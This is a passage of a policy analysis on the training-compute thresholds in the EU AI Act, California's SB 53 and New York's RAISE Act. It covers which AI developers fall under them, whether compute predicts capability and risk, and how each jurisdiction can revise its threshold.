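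A company described as developing frontier models may not be a frontier developer under the state acts. The Center for American Progress lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developing frontier models, behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It defines a frontier model by comparison with the best models of the day, which is closer to the EU's idea of high-impact capabilities than to the fixed numerical threshold in the state acts.

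Companies this large have either all of the state duties or none. Microsoft would become a large frontier developer on the day it began a training run that it planned to take past 10^26 operations. From January it would also have to register in New York. If the state makes those registrations public, they may be the best evidence of which companies have crossed the threshold.

The EU presumption, which requires more than 10^25 training operations, may also cover models from some smaller companies. Cursor's Composer 2, built on a Chinese model, probably took at least 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total. Inflection AI reported using 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2, so whether that model exceeds the threshold depends on how the company rounded. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5 but raised its estimate to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model was clearly better than Inflection-2.

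### Laboratories that may be in the lower tier

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any developer is in the states' lower tier. The most plausible candidates are young labs with famous founders and a lot of investor funding.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI could probably afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. Each has raised at least $2 billion. If Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations and cost about $500 million, training with 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million at the same rate. Nvidia has invested in all three, but only as a minority investor, so its revenue shouldn't count towards theirs.

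None of the three appears on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This is weak evidence that they fall below that threshold, because the list is old and leaves out anything a company hasn't announced.

**Safe Superintelligence** has said it doesn't intend to sell anything until it has built a safe superintelligence. Without a model on the EU market, it has no duties as a provider there unless the Commission's position on in-house use prevails. If it has begun a training run of more than 10^26 operations in California, it is a frontier developer under SB 53, but it has no release to report on. The RAISE Act probably doesn't reach it, since its offices are in California and Israel.

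**Thinking Machines** sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models that other companies trained. On the better reading of the state acts, the compute used to train those models doesn't count, and a customer's fine-tuning job uses very little by comparison. The company would be a frontier developer only if it had trained, or begun to train, a very large model of its own.

**Reflection AI**, a small company with headquarters in New York, plans to publish the weights of its models. If it trains a model there with more than 10^26 operations, the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, even before the model's release, but only with the short list of duties. Once the weights are available in Europe, the EU's much longer list of duties for systemic-risk models will also apply in full, whatever the company's revenue or the model's licence.

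### Developers outside all the heavy duties

Most American AI companies have no duties under the state acts and only light ones, or none, in the EU. Many build products on other developers' models instead of training their own. Others train models too small to trigger heavier duties.

IBM is an example of a rich company in this position. Its revenue was more than $60 billion in 2025, but its published Granite models appear to have been trained with well under 10^25 operations. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of companies' safety frameworks, notes that IBM has described its existing practices but has not published a framework for severe risks. Neither state act requires IBM to publish one.

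The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, trained the largest version of its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters and about 6 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which is roughly an eighth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold but above the 10^23 that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. The institute therefore needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if it offers the model in the EU.

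## Whether training compute picks out the right models, and who can change the thresholds

IBM and the Allen Institute avoid the heaviest duties because they trained their models with relatively little computation. Nobody had to test those models and find them harmless. A compute threshold picks out the right models only if four things are true:

- training a model with more computation makes it more capable
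- more capable models pose more of the risks that the laws address
- a developer can find out its training compute early and cheaply
- a fixed number keeps separating the leading models from the rest as the technology changes.

Training compute is still easy to estimate early. But the other assumptions behind the thresholds, especially that a fixed number could keep up with AI development, have weakened since 2023, when officials in Washington chose 10^26 operations and officials in Brussels chose 10^25.

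### Does more compute make a model more capable?

Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute usually perform better. Epoch AI relies on this relationship to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Its estimates are within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure on average, which would be very unlikely if compute and performance were unrelated, but an error of that size matters to a regulator deciding whether a model is above a threshold.

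The link is weaker across developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models and lists eight examples from March 2025. By the usual formula, at least four of the eight took less than 10^25 operations to pre-train. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 each took a little over 3 × 10^24, Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S about 5 × 10^24, and Meta's Llama 3.3 about 6 × 10^24. xAI's Grok-3, also on the list, took more than a hundred times as much as R1. The eight models weren't equally good, but experts classed them all as frontier models.

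Better algorithms explain part of this. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several designs that do more with less training. For example, Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as models of the usual design after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Amazon's Ergo leaves most of its parameters idle for each token, so training it took about a twentieth of the computation that a dense model of its size would have needed on the same data.

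Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10^26 operations to reach in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. The estimate is uncertain, and at the slow end of Epoch's range, with a halving every 14 months, the same performance would still take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold.

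OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably took less than a third as much computation to train as GPT-4, yet it scores about 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The original GPT-4 scored below 40% on the same set.

### Computation after training

Much of gpt-oss's advantage over GPT-4 comes from the long reasoning it writes out before answering. That takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, and none of the three laws counts it.

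Suppose a model has 5 × 10^10 active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 10^14 operations. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picks the best, the answer takes 10^17 operations, a thousand times as many, although the model's training compute is the same.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds two other ways a model can become more useful after training. A company can connect it to tools and a memory and let it work as an agent, or compress it to run on ordinary computers. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they probably overstate how far extra attempts can replace training in general.

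Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who found four ways to build a very capable model while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more computation when people run the model. The European Commission's counting rules largely cover the first three, because a provider that starts from existing weights must include the computation that produced them. On the better reading of the state acts, a company that starts from someone else's model doesn't have to include that computation. None of the three laws counts the extra computation used when people run the model.

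These techniques also improve the largest models, so if every developer uses them, the models with the most training may well remain the most capable. That is a good argument for using the thresholds to find the leading models, but a less convincing one for using them to find every model that could help someone build a weapon, because a smaller model may now be capable enough to do that.

### Does more capability bring more risk?

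Anthropic's Mythos is strong evidence that training compute can pick out the right models. Outsiders think it is one of the models that took the most computation to train. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House, which had opposed most AI regulation, briefly considered requiring a government review before such models are released, but settled for a voluntary scheme.

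But a model's training data can matter more than the amount of compute used to train it. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note, the US Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies also set a lower threshold for such models, 10^24 operations instead of 10^25. The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent, and none of them covers a model that can only design proteins.

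Bommasani and colleagues also object that training compute is a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. This matters more in the EU than in the two states, because systemic risk in the EU includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. A mediocre chatbot with 200 million users may do more of that kind of harm than an excellent one with 2,000, so it makes sense that the Commission can consider a model's reach when it designates one. The state acts don't take reach into account, but they are about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, for which capability is a better guide.

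### Easy to estimate early, hard to check

A developer reserves its chips before training, so it can estimate the total training compute in advance. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training and its impact only after release. Both measurements come too late to determine whether the developer must protect the model's weights during training.

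Knowing early whether a model is covered matters less for the states' transparency reports, which are due when a developer releases the model. By then a serious developer has test results, and a law could use them to decide which models it covers.

Compute is also harder for outsiders to check than test results, because another laboratory can repeat a test but can't recount the operations in someone else's data centre. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. They cite an earlier New York City law requiring employers to publish audits of their hiring software. Researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Compliance with the AI laws should be better, since there are only a few dozen plausible developers and officials know who most of them are, but a less famous company just above the threshold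 would be much easier to miss.

### The frontier has moved

The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. At that pace, raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would make up for only about 20 months of growth.

When the EU's negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, GPT-4 had been trained with about twice that much compute. Grok 4 was at about fifty times the threshold in July 2025, and an outside estimate puts Mythos at 130 times. Mythos has very probably also passed the state threshold.

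Growth in training compute pushes more ordinary models above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let more capable models stay below it. Changing the number can't fix both problems, because a higher threshold excludes more of the ordinary models but misses more of the efficient ones, and a lower threshold does the reverse. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons saw a case for raising the threshold, which would fit the Commission's wish to reduce the burden of its digital rules, and a case for lowering it, which would reflect what DeepSeek had achieved with little compute.

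Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the law. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. California and New York define catastrophic risk by the amount of harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear, and each year developers need less computation to build one. On that reasoning, the states' threshold should fall over time, unless defences such as vaccines and software patches improve as fast.

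### What each mistake costs

The most common mistake at the 10^25 FLOP threshold is covering a model that is no longer impressive. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B will be three years old when its transition period ends and the full duties begin. Nvidia can afford this, but the cost would matter much more to a small European developer with a mediocre model, unless it could rebut the presumption, which it may be able to do. The AI Office also has to spend staff time on these models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed the Commission's lack of resources among the obstacles to classifying models well.

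With a threshold of 10^26 operations, covering an outdated model adds very little work for its developer. Grok-3 will still count as a frontier model under the state acts in 2030, because the acts have no procedure for rebutting that classification. But SpaceX needs a framework for its newer models anyway, and a smaller developer only has to issue a short report with each release.

A missed model is a more serious problem in California and New York, because neither state can designate a model that falls below its threshold. The Commission can, although that may take months. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53, but acknowledged that some powerful models might not be covered.

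Amazon's Ergo may already be an example. By Raschka's figures, Ergo in December was about level with the best closed models of early June. Amazon probably trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, so neither state act requires a transparency report for it. If Amazon hasn't trained or begun training a model above that threshold, it also doesn't have to have a safety framework or report critical safety incidents.

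The paperwork for an unnecessary assessment might cost a company a few million dollars, which is very little compared with the damage from the catastrophes that the state acts address. This is a good argument for a low threshold with an easy exemption for harmless models. A low threshold would burden companies less in California and New York than in the EU, because the states impose lighter duties, yet the states' threshold is ten times higher.

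Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold, leaving their models more error-prone than they need to be. A company that expects to finish at 1.1 × 10^25 might well do this to avoid the EU's duties. Stopping early seems unlikely at 10^26, where avoiding some reports would mean weakening a product that cost $100 million or more.

### Compute as a first filter

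Few defenders of compute thresholds think training compute is enough by itself. Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using it alone. They write that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an "initial filter" that identifies, with little effort, developers who deserve a closer look. Public commenters on their draft disagreed about whether compute thresholds are worth having, but everyone who addressed the thresholds agreed that they have significant flaws. Ansari similarly calls them a useful pre-screen that doesn't govern what happens after training.

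The other tests have problems too. Experts don't agree on which evaluations of dangerous abilities are reliable enough to use in law. Counting users is hard for open-weight models, whose developers often don't know who is running them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize the use of compute, but they accept that companies need a clear line and that a qualitative test with many parts would create too much uncertainty. A compute filter meets that need fairly well, because companies below the line can usually carry on and officials need to look closely only at those above it.

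The EU AI Act works roughly this way, since providers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall outside it. But there are still no official benchmarks for the closer look.

Neither state act provides for a closer look at the model. SB 53 took much from the Working Group's report, including its emphasis on transparency, but not its advice against using compute alone. The revenue test doesn't make up for this, because it measures the company rather than the model.

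### How the Commission can change the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without the full legislative procedure, according to its answers to common questions. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

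The word "shall" makes this a duty, and the European Commission says it "must adjust" the threshold when necessary. In practice, the Commission decides when an adjustment is necessary. The article sets no review date or formula, so the threshold would not change automatically even if training runs grew tenfold.

The Commission could change the training compute threshold or add others. According to the act's explanatory text, thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks, and could take account of how many people it may affect. The Commission could therefore add a threshold based on benchmark scores or number of users. Replacing training compute with a measure of computation during use might need new legislation, because the presumption refers specifically to computation used for training.

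Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states. The AI Board, which represents their governments, also discusses drafts. After adoption, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. An act adopted in December 2026 couldn't normally take effect before March 2027.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would probably no longer cover Nemotron-4 340B or Ergo. A model below the new threshold would still be a systemic-risk model if it matched the most advanced models, but someone would have to show that it did. The change would also affect companies that fine-tune a systemic-risk model without knowing its training compute. Their substitute figure, a third of the current threshold, would presumably also rise tenfold.

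### The dispute over 10^25

In early 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how much it could do with limited computation, lawyers and officials were discussing whether to move the threshold, even though the duties had not yet begun. Erben and colleagues, advising the Commission's research centre, recommended a threshold of 10^26 with periodic reviews, and some in the industry wanted the same figure in place before August 2025.

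France and Germany also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

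The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not change the AI Act's compute threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that this was a missed opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note moved the criteria for systemic risk to a list of lower priorities, though it wasn't clear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting them that year. This combination is odd because a higher threshold would make the other ways of identifying powerful models more important, and clearer criteria would make them easier to use.

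By April the Commission still hadn't promised to change the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. He described the problem as a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. A provider that has spent a year preparing for the full duties may not welcome a new threshold just as the Commission starts to enforce those duties.

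The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July, days before enforcement began. The AI Board met again on 17 September and 18 November. None of the documents it lists as endorsed concerns the threshold, but the Board could have discussed a draft without endorsing it. It isn't publicly clear whether the Commission has settled on a figure, so for now providers have to plan for 10^25.

### How California and New York can change theirs

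SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether the definition of a frontier model still picks out models at the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow. It also reviews the revenue test to make sure the heavier duties fall on well-resourced developers.

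The act directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple to use, and that outsiders can verify. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended weighing the same three qualities. A training compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The department also has to follow any definition in federal law that fits the act's purposes. The draft in Congress keeps the 10^26 threshold, so it would give California little reason to change its threshold.

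The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a bill to make them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the first recommendations. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs will have grown fourfold in that year. Lawmakers could act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote.

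New York's new oversight office could use its rule-making power to settle how developers count training compute. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, and the power to implement a law doesn't normally include the power to rewrite its definitions, so changing the figure would probably take another act of the legislature.

Nothing ensures that the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois match. If California changes its threshold in 2028, a developer could be covered in one state and not in the others until the other legislatures make the same change.
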